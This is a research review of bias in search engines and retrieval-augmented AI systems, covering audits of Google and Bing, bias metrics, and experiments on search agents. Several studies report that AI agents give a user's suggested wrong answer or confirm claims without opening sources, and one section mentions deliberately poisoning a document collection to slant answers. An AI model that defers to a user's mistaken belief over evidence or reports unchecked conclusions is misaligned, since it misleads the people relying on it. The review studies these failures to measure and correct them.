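Search engines can influence a query before the person finishes typing it by showing suggestions below the search box. These suggestions come partly from earlier searches, so they can reinforce themselves. Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, describe how Google suggested terms related to prostitution when people searched for Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president. Her 2012 lawsuit against Google drew media attention, which led more people to search for and click on those suggestions.

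Haak and Schaer collected Google's suggestions for the names of 55 German politicians in February 2022. They entered each name alone and followed by each letter of the alphabet, then entered the resulting suggestions as new queries, up to eight levels deep. This produced 21,407 suggestions, which they grouped into politics, places and personal matters.

Women's names led to a larger share of political suggestions than men's, but earlier studies that used only the first ten suggestions found the opposite. Current ministers' names also led to more political suggestions and fewer personal ones. The significant p-values ranged from 0.015 to 0.049, and the researchers tested many combinations of group and topic, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

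This audit examined which subjects Google suggested, but not whether the suggestions favored one side of a dispute. Researchers could test for that by entering neutral beginnings of queries, such as "raising the minimum wage", and recording which side each suggested completion takes. If most completions assumed job losses, people with no opinion could submit a slanted query.

The headlines on a results page can also influence the next query. In *The Power of Framing* (2025), participants searched for five rounds and saw headlines filtered to favor one type of framing, such as conflict or human interest. The headlines affected later queries, especially the next one, but participants' own earlier queries had more influence. A slanted first query could therefore affect a whole search session, partly through its results and partly because people tend to keep searching in the same way.

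### How audits score a results page

In an audit, researchers submit chosen queries to a working search engine and record the results. To measure the slant of a results page, they label each result as supporting the claim, opposing it, neutral or irrelevant. The simplest score is the number of supporting results minus the number of opposing ones, divided by the total number of results. This score weights all results equally, although people give most attention to those at the top of the page.

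Gezici, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Metrics for Measuring Bias in Search Engine Results*, adapt three standard measures of search quality for this purpose, two of which give more weight to higher ranks. One of them is

bias = (1 − p) × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ × sᵢ

Here i is the rank, and sᵢ is 1 for a supporting result, −1 for an opposing one and 0 for anything else. The constant p is the chance that a reader who looks at one result goes on to the next. Gezici and colleagues set it to 0.8, which gives the first result a weight of 0.20, the second 0.16 and the tenth 0.03.

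Suppose a page of ten results about the minimum wage has articles supporting the job-loss claim at ranks 1, 2 and 4, articles opposing it at ranks 7, 9 and 10, and neutral articles elsewhere. The simple score is 0 because each side has three articles. When articles are weighted by rank, the supporting ones contribute 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.46 and the opposing ones 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.11. The page's bias is therefore 0.35 toward the claim. A page of ten supporting articles would score 0.89.

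Averaging these scores over many queries can hide bias, since a results page that leans toward one claim cancels out one that leans against another. Gezici and colleagues therefore also average the scores' absolute values. But that average would be above zero even if a coin toss decided which side each result took. For pages of ten results that all take a side, it would be about 0.25 for the simple score, so auditors need to compare their figure with the one expected by chance.

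Stance bias and ideological bias also need separate scores. In the United States, liberals tend to support legal abortion, while conservatives tend to support the embargo on Cuba. If a search engine's results favored the liberal side of both questions, they would support legal abortion and oppose the embargo, so the engine's average stance bias could be zero even though its ideological bias was large. Gezici and colleagues examined Google and Bing news results for 57 controversial questions and found no significant stance bias in either engine, but both favored the liberal side.

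Each of these scores describes a single page, so researchers still need to compare opposing queries to tell whether a search engine favors results that agree with the query or favors the same side whatever the query says. Many audits submit only one version of each query.

### Opposing queries in academic search

For *Examining bias perpetuation in academic search engines* (2024), Kacperski, Bielig and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar in September 2022 for the risks and the benefits of six topics, using opposing queries such as "coffee consumption health risks" and "coffee consumption health benefits". They recorded the top ten results several times a day for eight days.

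The researchers then read the 242 different abstracts they had collected and gave each a score of 1 if it reported only benefits, −1 if it reported only risks, and 0 if it reported both or neither. The table shows how much higher the average score was for the benefits query than for the risks query.

| Topic | Google Scholar | Semantic Scholar |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Vaccines | 0.60 | 0.07 |
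| Covid vaccines | 0.15 | −0.33 |
| Internet use | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Social media | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Average of the six | 0.36 | 0.35 |

A difference of 0.60 is equivalent to replacing three risks-only articles in a list of ten with three benefits-only ones. In 10 of the 12 combinations of topic and engine, the results shifted toward the side named in the query.

Kacperski and colleagues conclude that Semantic Scholar's results differ less overall than Google Scholar's, but the two averages are almost identical. They base this conclusion on a comparison that applies only to the health topics. On the three technology topics, Semantic Scholar's results shifted more than Google Scholar's. Six topics are too few to show that health and technology differ in general, and the shifts were not consistently larger or smaller on topics that people rated as more polarizing.

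Semantic Scholar returned more favorable articles about covid vaccines when the query asked for risks. Kacperski and colleagues suggest that the search engine may be matching the word "risks", since an article can discuss the risks at length and still conclude that the benefits are greater.

Most of these results are probably what a user would want, since they searched for one side. The list becomes harmful when a researcher treats it as a fair sample of the literature.

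### Election topics on Google and Bing

A more recent audit by Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski (2026), *Bias or Balance?*, used 38 claims, such as "The EU should be allowed to levy its own taxes", from Germany's main voting advice tool. The researchers wrote a query for each claim and collected the top ten results from Google and Bing shortly before the 2024 European Parliament election. Five students judged whether each page agreed with the claim, disagreed or was neutral.

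About half of the pages were neutral. On Google, 21% agreed with the claim and 13% disagreed, and on Bing 36% agreed and 5% disagreed. Schultheiß and colleagues think the engines may have detected an attitude in the queries and favored results that shared it, and that Bing may be more susceptible to this than Google. But they acknowledge that the tool's editors may have worded the claims so that agreement was the more common view.

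Other details fit the second explanation, or a preference for official sources. Of the 81 pages from public authorities that agreed with a claim on Bing, 55 came from the European Union's website, which tends to support EU policy. Results often opposed claims that went against that policy. On Google, 60% of pages disagreed with abandoning the EU's climate neutrality goal, and on Bing, 60% disagreed with lifting sanctions on Russia. An engine that mainly favored pages that agreed with the query would have returned more support for both claims.

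The students' judgments were unreliable. They agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.158, where 1 is perfect agreement), and different students judged the two engines, so part of the difference between Google and Bing may come from the judges.

Schultheiß and colleagues also question whether search engines should return equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing pages. On climate change, an evenly split results page could give denial more credibility than the evidence supports.

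### AI answers to slanted questions

Few audits of AI answer engines have varied the slant of a question while keeping its topic the same. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) did so with 157 questions about pregnancy and baby care, each written in three versions, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?". In April 2025, Google produced an AI Overview, a generated answer at the top of the page, for all three versions of 118 questions. Two people labeled the answers as mainly positive, mainly negative or neutral.

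The question's slant was not statistically significantly associated with the answer's slant (p = 0.08). Two 2024 studies had reported that AI search engines agree with slanted questions, but Hu and colleagues point out that neither controlled for both topic and question type.

This result doesn't rule out an effect of wording. The statistical test treated the 354 answers as unrelated, although each question appears three times, so differences between topics, such as juice and alcohol, can hide a smaller effect. Comparing the positive and negative versions of each question would be more likely to detect it. Medical questions also often have an accepted answer, so the finding may not apply to political disputes.

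Google displayed a featured snippet, a passage copied from one website, for 48% of the negative questions and 25% of the neutral ones. When a snippet appeared with an AI Overview, the two were inconsistent about a third of the time. The wording of a question can therefore change the information a person sees even if the AI Overview stays the same.

Other recent audits measure whether answers are one-sided. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of debate questions, and Copilot's did so for 94.8%. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's AI answers sometimes took a position on controversial questions, such as whether the military should use robots. Neither finding is evidence of stance matching, because a one-sided answer can still disagree with the person who asked.

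An AI answer can also follow the question's slant when retrieval plays no part. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that language models answered health questions correctly most often when the question's framing agreed with the correct answer and least often when it conflicted with it. This held even when the researchers supplied a single document. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models supported a position much more strongly when explicitly asked to than when the question only implied it.

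*Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared AI and traditional search on 11,000 real queries and found that different systems gave different sources for the same query. Most of the queries were neutral requests for information. The paper recommends that future audits use politically charged queries and label the stance of the sources, which would test for stance matching more directly.

### What people see and what they click

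People also choose which results to open, so their reading can be one-sided even when the results page isn't. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) compared the news in people's Google results with the news they visited during periods in 2018 and 2020. Differences in what partisans saw were small and inconsistent, and differences in their queries and demographics explained part of them.

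Partisans differed more consistently in the news they visited. When the researchers controlled for other factors, strong Democrats visited news that was 0.10 points further left on the study's scale than the news independents visited in 2018, and 0.03 points further left in 2020. Strong Republicans visited news that was further right than independents' by 0.10 points in 2018 and 0.08 in 2020. Right-leaning people were also more likely than independents to click on right-leaning sources in their Google results, even after the researchers accounted for what they searched for.

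This is evidence against blaming the search engine alone. But stance matching works through the query, so an analysis that controls for queries removes its effect along with other differences in what people search for. It is more informative that the differences in what people saw were small even before controlling for queries. They can still be larger for the few queries that take a side. An average over all searches would hide this, since one study cited by Schultheiß and colleagues found that only about 4% of searches had a political context.

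Search can bring people of different politics to the same websites. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed people on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured how much the visitors to each news site varied politically. The average variance was 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for visits without it. However, each reader of a site with a politically mixed audience may not see a mixture of views, because liberals and conservatives could reach the same newspaper through opposing queries and read different articles there.

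### Why an audit can't identify the cause

An auditor sees the query and the results page, but not most of the steps between them. A search engine may rewrite the query, combine several retrieval methods, rank pages partly by past clicks and remove some results. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching, though it didn't broaden every slanted query. Hu and colleagues found 157 AI Overviews that were in the code of Google's pages but that Google had hidden from users. These often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination content.

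Bing's surplus of pages that agreed with election claims could come from embeddings that favor agreement, words shared with the claim, a collection with more pages on that side, or clicks. For example, if people who search for "nuclear energy is bad" mostly open critical articles, an engine that learns from clicks will rank those articles higher for that query, even if its embeddings contain no information about stance.

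Reversing the claim in the query would show whether the surplus of agreeing documents comes only from the collection, but researchers still couldn't separate the effects of embeddings, shared words and clicks. A balanced page of results doesn't rule out a preference in the embeddings either, because a later step may have corrected it. To separate the causes, researchers need access to the engine's parts so they can replace the embedding model or turn off the click data while keeping the queries and the collection the same.

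## How skewed results affect the answers of AI systems

Researchers who build their own RAG system can replace one part at a time and measure how much of a skew in the search results reaches the answer. Search agents are harder to study because they also decide what to search for and what to read.

### Three biases in one pipeline

*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on questions with more than one acceptable answer. Each of the 200 political questions came with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from. One asked how changing the minimum wage affects workers and businesses. The 145 gender questions asked the model to name a person, such as an athlete known for breaking records, and either a man or a woman could be correct. The retriever gave the language model only its top document.

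They scored documents and answers on the same scale:

bias = average of (b₁ − b₂)

In the political test, b₁ is 1 if a text takes a conservative view, b₂ is 1 if it takes a liberal view, and each is 0 otherwise. Bias therefore ranges from −1 (entirely liberal) to +1 (entirely conservative). In the gender test, it ranges from −1 (entirely male) to +1 (entirely female).

The language model's bias is its score when it answers without a document. The embedder's bias is the score of the documents it ranks first, so it includes any bias in the document collection. The system's bias is the score of the answers the model gives after reading those documents. The embedder had a political bias of −0.43.

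| Language model | Political bias alone | With a retrieved document | Embedder bias needed for a system bias of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.14 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |

How far a document moves an answer depends on how closely the language model follows it, which varies with the model and the subject. Adding the embedder's bias to the language model's therefore doesn't give the system's overall bias, and averaging them doesn't reliably give it either. For Llama 8B, the sum would be −1.28, which is outside the scale, but the system's actual bias was −0.50. In the gender test, the embedder's bias was −0.25 and Llama 8B's was −0.52, but the combined system's was −0.62.

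### A roughly linear relation

To find out how the system responds to the embedder, Kim and colleagues trained 60 versions of a small embedder for each test, rewarding it for retrieving documents about women or with conservative views. They chose 20 versions that covered the full range of bias and combined each with all six language models. For each model, the system's bias rose roughly in a straight line as the embedder's bias rose:

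R = s × E + L + ε

R is the system's bias, E is the embedder's bias, and L is the language model's bias on its own. The sensitivity s is the share of a change in the embedder's bias that reaches the answers. The last term, ε, covers everything else, such as how good or relevant the documents are.

The term ε, which Kim and colleagues call noise, can be large. The system using Llama 8B had a bias of −0.50 when the embedder's was −0.43, and a bias of 0 when the embedder's was 0.40. A line through those points has a slope of about 0.6 and gives the system a bias of −0.24 when the embedder has none. The model's bias alone was −0.85, so ε is about 0.6. Documents with no bias on average would therefore remove most of this model's own bias. This may be partly due to the prompt's instruction to answer "based on the CONTEXT" whenever there was a document. A different prompt could make the answers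 less sensitive to the search results.

The same rough calculation for the political test gives slopes of about 1.0 for Llama 405B, 0.5 for Mistral and 0.1 for Gemma 27B. For gender, all six slopes are between 0.8 and 1.1. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models follow the supplied text more closely. They also suggest that safety training has taught models to avoid stereotypes about jobs and pronouns, but has not taught them to balance the names of famous people.

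These slopes give a rough estimate of how much stance matching would matter in a fixed pipeline. Tang and colleagues found that the lean of the top ten results differed by 0.023 to 0.045 between opposing political queries. With a slope of 0.6, this difference would move the answers by about 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is an extrapolation, because Kim and colleagues supplied one document instead of ten. It also leaves out the direct effect of a slanted question on the language model.

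### An embedder biased the other way

For most combinations of model and test, making the system neutral required an embedder biased in the opposite direction from the language model. The required bias was 0.32 to 0.38 toward women in the gender test and, for five of the six models, 0.04 to 0.53 toward conservative views in the political test. An embedder with 109 million parameters could therefore offset the bias of a language model with 405 billion.

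Retraining the embedder reduced search quality only slightly. On general search tests, the original embedder scored 0.526 for the quality of its first result, and the versions that balanced the political answers scored 0.481 to 0.526. Kim and colleagues also tried shifting each query's vector along the direction of the word "republican", which lowered the score to as low as 0.369. Picking at random from the top eight documents had almost no effect, since most of the eight leaned the same way. Another model, Qwen 2 7B, had such a strong political lean and such low sensitivity that no embedder could balance it.

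The right amount of opposite bias also depends on the collection. When Kim and colleagues varied the share of documents on each side, an embedder that balanced the answers for an evenly split collection still did so after small changes, but not after large ones. Wu and Saxena (2025) warn in *Epistemic Bias Injection* that someone can also deliberately shift a collection's balance by adding true but one-sided passages.

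As with the audit scores, a system bias of 0 is an average, so strong leans in opposite directions can cancel out. The labels are also uncertain. In a small check on political documents, the language model's labels matched people's 60% of the time, and people agreed with one another 64% of the time.

More importantly for belief confirmation, the questions were neutral, so this method corrects fixed skew but not stance matching. In the earlier example with two minimum-wage documents, correcting only the fixed skew would give each person the document that agrees with them as the top result.

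### When the user suggests a wrong answer

A fixed pipeline searches once, but an agent writes several queries, so its later searches can correct a bad first one or add to the error. Xiao and Yu tested which happens when the user suggests a wrong answer.

The test used 200 fictional worlds, each with three documents supporting the right answer, three supporting a wrong one, and some unrelated documents. One question asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Firsthand records from the time credited Dagny Vantiel, the right answer, and later records credited Maren Corvane. In one condition, the agent received only the question. In the other, the user added that they believed the answer was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The agent could then take eight actions, using each to run a search that returned up to three documents or to open one document.

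Here, counter-evidence means the documents that support the right answer. The first three columns of figures show how the wrong suggestion changed each rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Correct answers | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Gave the suggested answer after opening counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 | 0% |
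| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 | 0% |

Xiao and Yu detected no loss of accuracy for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The other six models lost between 15 and 44 points and failed at different steps.

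The two GPT models mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. Luna found at least some of it in 76% of the worlds without the suggestion and in 20.5% with it, because the suggestion changed its queries. The share of queries that named the wrong candidate rose from 14% to 79%, and the share of searches that returned more documents for that candidate than against it rose from 40% to 84%. People's queries also lean toward their beliefs (the narrow search effect), but only weakly on average.

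With the suggestion, Qwen3-Next still retrieved the counter-evidence in most worlds but opened it less often. Among the runs that retrieved any such documents, the share in which it opened at least one fell from 77% without the suggestion to 39% with it.

Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax usually opened the counter-evidence but still lost accuracy. MiniMax gave the wrong answer the user had suggested in 45% of the runs in which it had opened a document against that answer. It gave the same answer in 23% of such runs when the user had suggested nothing, so the suggestion accounts for only part of these errors.

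The search tool in this experiment matched keywords and used no embeddings, so the GPT models' one-sided results came from their own queries and not from a retriever that favors agreement. A query that contains "Maren Corvane" matches documents that contain the name, and Xiao and Yu had also given the two sides different vocabularies. An agent that was only checking the suggestion might well write such a query, so the experiment can't show whether the models favored supporting evidence or simply repeated the name.

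A dense retriever might have improved the results. All six documents are about who wrote the same tables, so their embeddings might be close together and the search might return both sides. But it might also have made the results worse by ranking the documents that name Corvane higher, through stance matching or literal matching, which would add to the tilt in the query.

When the user suggested the right answer, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points, so the harm from wrong suggestions could reflect reliance on the user or sycophancy as much as confirmation bias. Accuracy changed much less when agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching. The changes ranged from −6.0 to +9.5 points, and only GLM-5's gain was statistically detectable. However, the questions were about a fictional world, where an agent has little basis for a confident hypothesis, so its own hypotheses may matter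 more on questions about the real world.

### Two corrective instructions

Xiao and Yu then kept the wrong suggestion and gave the agent one of two added instructions. The first was to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the wrong suggestion alone.

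| Model | Search for evidence against | Open a source for each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

The first instruction recovered nearly all of Sol's 42-point loss and more than two thirds of Luna's. The second helped them less, which makes sense if their main problem was retrieval, because an agent can't open a source for a candidate its searches never found.

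For other models, accuracy did not depend only on how much counter-evidence the agent read. GLM-5's accuracy rose 30 points, although the share of its runs in which it opened counter-evidence rose only 1.5 points, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate. Xiao and Yu describe these trials as exploratory, and they tested only six models. A developer would therefore need to test such an instruction on their own model before relying on it.

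### Tests that could prove a guess wrong

Language models also favor confirming evidence when no user has suggested an answer and no search engine is involved. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason ran in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, then said whether each new set of three they proposed fit it too. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Suppose someone guesses that the rule is even numbers that rise by two. Testing 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, which is consistent with the guess. Testing 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, which proves the guess wrong because those numbers don't fit it.

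Jhaveri and colleagues allowed 11 models up to 45 such tests in each of 80 games. Every model made more tests that fit its current guess than tests that went against it. Models that made a higher proportion of tests against their guess generally found the rule more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about two tests against its guess for every three that fit it, and found the rule in 73% of games. Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning found it in 6%.

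More reasoning did not make the models test their guesses more critically. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

Two prompts borrowed from research on people helped. One told the model to reverse some property of its last test, and the other asked it to look for two complementary rules at once. Average success rose from 42% to about 56% among the six models that reasoned before answering. Results were mixed for models that answered directly, and the second prompt cut Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 10%. Training can also instill the habit these prompts encourage. After training on its own answers to the first prompt, Qwen3-8B got better at correcting its mistakes in competition mathematics. Given five more attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems on one test, compared with 33% before the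 training.

Testing a guess with an example that fits it isn't always biased. As Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, such a test can prove the guess wrong when the real rule is narrower than the guess. Searching makes contrary evidence even easier to find, because a query worded in favor of a hypothesis can return documents against it. How often this happens depends on the retriever, so stance matching would do the most harm to agents that already word their queries to confirm their hypotheses.

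### Evidence that an agent finds but does not read

An agent that never finds the key document rarely answers correctly. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on 366 questions for which some had retrieved the key evidence and others had not. The agents that had retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that had not.

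Walters, Chen and Toni collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended for *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026). In one run in August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna to check the claim that Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal. It searched once, received 18 results, opened none and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss in March. Luna answered without opening a page 53.6% of the time when it used its usual web search.

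In a controlled version, seven model configurations searched the same ten results for each fact, which always included a page with the current answer. The models opened no page in 2.6% to 76.0% of runs, depending on the model. They gave an outdated answer in 6.4% of these runs, compared with 1.3% of runs in which they opened a page and cited it. For sports facts, the open-weight models gave an outdated answer in 20.2% of runs in which they opened no page and 2.1% of runs in which they opened and cited one.

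This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of reading, because the weakest model, Qwen3-8B, also opened the fewest pages. A second test gives better evidence that reading itself helps. Walters and colleagues tested 50 outdated sports claims with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. Gemma-4-31B had accepted 14 of the claims when it had to find the page itself, but accepted none when given the page. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 of 49 claims accepted to 8 of 49.

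Some errors remain even when the evidence is in the prompt. Walters and colleagues estimated which football club Qwen3-8B favored as a player's team at each layer. When the model answered incorrectly, it favored the player's new club in the upper layers but switched to the old one just before the output. A retriever with search-by-answer bias might favor the same outdated answer, and the two errors would then reinforce each other.

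Search still helped far more than it hurt here, raising accuracy on claim checks by 27 to 42 points. These facts also have one current answer, unlike policy disputes. Answering from snippets could be riskier for disputes, because a snippet may include the sentence that matches the query and omit objections further down the page. None of these studies tested this risk.

### The order of the results

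Stance matching often changes only the order of documents, but order can affect an agent's answer even when the agent receives both sides. In another part of their study, Xiao and Yu gave agents a first page with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document, then swapped the right and wrong documents. Agents had three actions in total. Putting the wrong document first increased wrong answers by 7.6 to 66.0 points in nine of the ten models, while missing responses made the result for the tenth unclear.

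When the same models received the full text of all the evidence in the prompt, document order had a detectable effect on only one of them. Order may matter more when a model has to choose which documents to open. In the runs with the wrong document first, Opus 5 gave no wrong answers in the 58 runs in which it opened a document supporting the right answer, but it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the others. MiniMax still gave the wrong answer in 66% of the runs in which it opened such a document. The limit of three actions probably enlarges these effects, but they suggest that a difference in similarity could change an agent's answer even when it is too small to remove a document from the list.

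### Whether small effects compound

An agent's first results influence its second query, so a small skew might grow with every search. No study described here measures whether skew from stance matching in embeddings grows this way. The following is an inference from a simple invented model.

Let h be the agent's lean toward a hypothesis, from −1 to 1. After each search, it mixes its old lean with the lean of the new results:

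new h = (1 − w) × h + w × (f + m × h)

Suppose an agent gives weight w to new search results, which have a fixed skew f and follow the agent's current lean with strength m. Each search multiplies the influence of the agent's starting lean by 1 − w(1 − m). Over many searches, the agent's lean settles at f / (1 − m), so the results' tendency to follow that lean also magnifies any fixed skew.

The largest gap between opposing queries in Tang and colleagues' paired test was 0.045. If those queries represent leans of −1 and 1, m is about 0.02. For an agent that writes one-sided queries, m could be much larger. When the user suggested a wrong answer, 84% of Luna's searches favored it and 9% opposed it, a difference of 75 percentage points, or 0.75. The table uses 0.02 and 0.75 as rough values of m and sets w to 0.3.

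| Source of the matching | m | Starting lean left after five searches | Fixed skew multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17% | 1 |
| Retriever only | 0.02 | 18% | 1.02 |
| One-sided queries | 0.75 | 68% | 4 |

In this model, a retriever's weak preference for documents that agree with the query hardly compounds by itself. A strong feedback loop arises only when an agent words its queries to suit its hypothesis.

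The model assumes that the agent averages its evidence. An agent that instead counts every agreeing result as new support could become overconfident from a weak skew. If each of ten searches added 0.1 to the log-odds of a claim (the logarithm of the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false), the agent's confidence would rise from 50% to 73%. Much of that support might come from repeated results. *ITER* (2026) analyzed 26,482 agent runs and found that agents' successive queries stay similar. All ten results were new in the first search, 7.6 in the second and 3.9 on average from the eighth onward. Repetition limits how much new one-sided evidence an agent can collect, but an agent that counts the same article three times would still grow more certain.

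The closest measurement comes from *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), by a separate group, Xiao, Wang and colleagues. They ran a public research agent on 36 debate claims, with a fixed set of documents for each. Each run had two versions that began with the same query. The ranking favored documents that supported the claim in one version and documents that opposed it in the other. After two searches, the average stance of the documents the agent had read differed by 0.58 between the versions, on a scale from −1 to 1. By the fourth search, the agent had written different queries in the two versions in 64% of the pairs.

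The skew in the ranking therefore spread to the agent's own queries, but the effect doesn't seem to have grown much over later searches. When Xiao and colleagues compared the documents that the two versions read at the same point, 68.5% were identical over the first two searches and 66.4% over all four. Four searches may be too few for a large difference to develop. The ranking also stayed skewed throughout, so the later differences may come from the ranking as well as from the agent's earlier reading.

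Other evidence suggests that a bad start can last. Zhou and colleagues traced about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, to the early choice of what to explore. On GAIA, a test of more general tasks, the figure was about 6%, so the danger depends on how many directions look plausible at the start. *FALCA* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which agents carry weak candidates from one step to the next, and adds a component that challenges them. (A later section covers pipelines that look for counter-evidence.)

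Xiao and Yu tested the effect of past work by giving agents a record of ten steps along a dead end. Compared with an equally long record of neutral steps, this record made seven models 3.6 to 17.4 points less likely to switch to a productive line of search. Qwen3-Next became 63.5 points less likely to switch, and MiniMax was unaffected. Describing the work as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. However, the experiment did not test searches that seemed to confirm a belief.

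To test directly whether skew compounds across searches, researchers could give two copies of an agent first pages of results that favor opposite sides, then have both use the same retriever for the rest of the run. If the documents they read differed more with each search, the agent's own choices would be compounding the skew, whereas if the documents differed less, later searches would be correcting it. Repeating the test with retrievers that match stance more or less strongly would show how much the embedding adds to the skew.

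## Retrievers that can be told which side to find

Telling an agent to look for evidence against its hypothesis helps only if its search tool can find that evidence. In stance-aware retrieval, a query combines a claim with an instruction, as in "Find arguments against the claim that raising the minimum wage destroys jobs". The retriever should return documents that are about the claim and on the requested side. Ordinary dense retrievers do this poorly, partly because opposite claims have similar vectors. Training them on stance helps a great deal, though it can make them more likely to return off-topic documents.

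### From classifying stance to searching for it

The 2019 system STANCY, by Popat and colleagues, classifies stance but doesn't search. It takes a claim and a short argument and predicts whether the argument supports or opposes the claim. Part of its training loss depends on the cosine between a vector for the claim and a vector for the argument:

loss = 1 − cos, if the argument supports the claim

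loss = max(0, cos), if the argument opposes it

An argument whose cosine similarity to the claim is 0.7 has a loss of 0.3 if it supports the claim and 0.7 if it opposes it. Training therefore moves supporting arguments toward the claim and moves opposing ones away until their cosine with it is 0 or less. Adding this loss term to an ordinary classifier raised its F1 score from 77.6% to 80.0% on arguments from debate websites, where people scored 90.9%. The system correctly identified 85% of supporting arguments but only 75% of opposing ones.

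A search engine couldn't use this loss as it stands. Unrelated texts should also have a cosine near 0, so a search for opposing arguments couldn't distinguish them from off-topic texts. STANCY doesn't have this problem because someone has already paired each argument with a claim on the same topic. STANCY also computes each argument's vector from the claim and the argument together, so a search engine couldn't store the vectors in advance.

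*TATA* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) trained separate embeddings for topic and stance. Topic embeddings are similar for texts on the same topic, and stance embeddings are similar for texts that take the same stance, even on different topics. A classifier that combined the two scored 0.771 on topics that were not in its training data, compared with 0.723 for the best earlier system. The stance embedding would be useless for search by itself, because it groups texts supporting a minimum wage with texts supporting nuclear power.

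### Measuring obedience with p-recall

Zhao and colleagues turned the problem into a search test in 2024 with PIR, the benchmark whose neutral queries retrieved mostly supporting documents. It has 7,494 queries from six datasets. Each underlying question appears with at least two perspectives, such as for and against, left-wing and right-wing media, or two countries where a news event might have happened. The score is called p-recall:

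p-recall@k = average over questions of (average over perspectives of success)

Success is 1 if the right document for the requested perspective is among the top k results, and 0 otherwise. A retriever that finds the supporting document when asked for it but misses the opposing one when asked for that scores 0.5 on that question. With k set to 5, the best retriever scored 52.1% on debate arguments and 10.8% on news from a requested political side.

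This measure is lenient because the documents for both sides can fit in the top five. A retriever that always returned both would score 100% even if it ignored the instruction. NevIR's rule is a stricter test of whether the retriever responds to the requested side, because the retriever must reverse the order of two passages when the question is reversed.

### Projecting the query

The requested side often takes up only one or two words of a query, so the rest of the query can drown it out. Zhao and colleagues try to correct this without any training. They compute a vector p for the perspective phrase alone, such as "Find a claim that opposes the argument", and change the query vector q to

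q_p = q − (q · p / ‖p‖²) p

The paper describes this as emphasizing the perspective, but the formula removes the part of the query that points along p and keeps the part at right angles to it.

Suppose q is (0.6, 0.8) and p is (2, 0). Then q · p is 1.2 and ‖p‖² is 4, so the formula subtracts 0.3 × (2, 0) = (0.6, 0) from q and leaves (0, 0.8). A document at (0.8, 0.6), which points partly along p, had a cosine of 0.96 with the original query but has 0.60 with the new one. A document at (0, 1) rises from 0.80 to 1 and now ranks first. A second version of the method also removes the direction of p from the documents.

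The average p-recall rose from 44.3% to 46.0% with the first version and 46.4% with the second. With the first version, it rose from 52.1% to 55.4% on debate arguments and from 10.8% to 23.4% on political news, but fell from 11.0% to 5.3% on a news test about topics and countries. Without the political news test, the average would have dropped slightly. Simply adding separate vectors for the question and the perspective gave an average of 45.8%, almost as high as with the projection.

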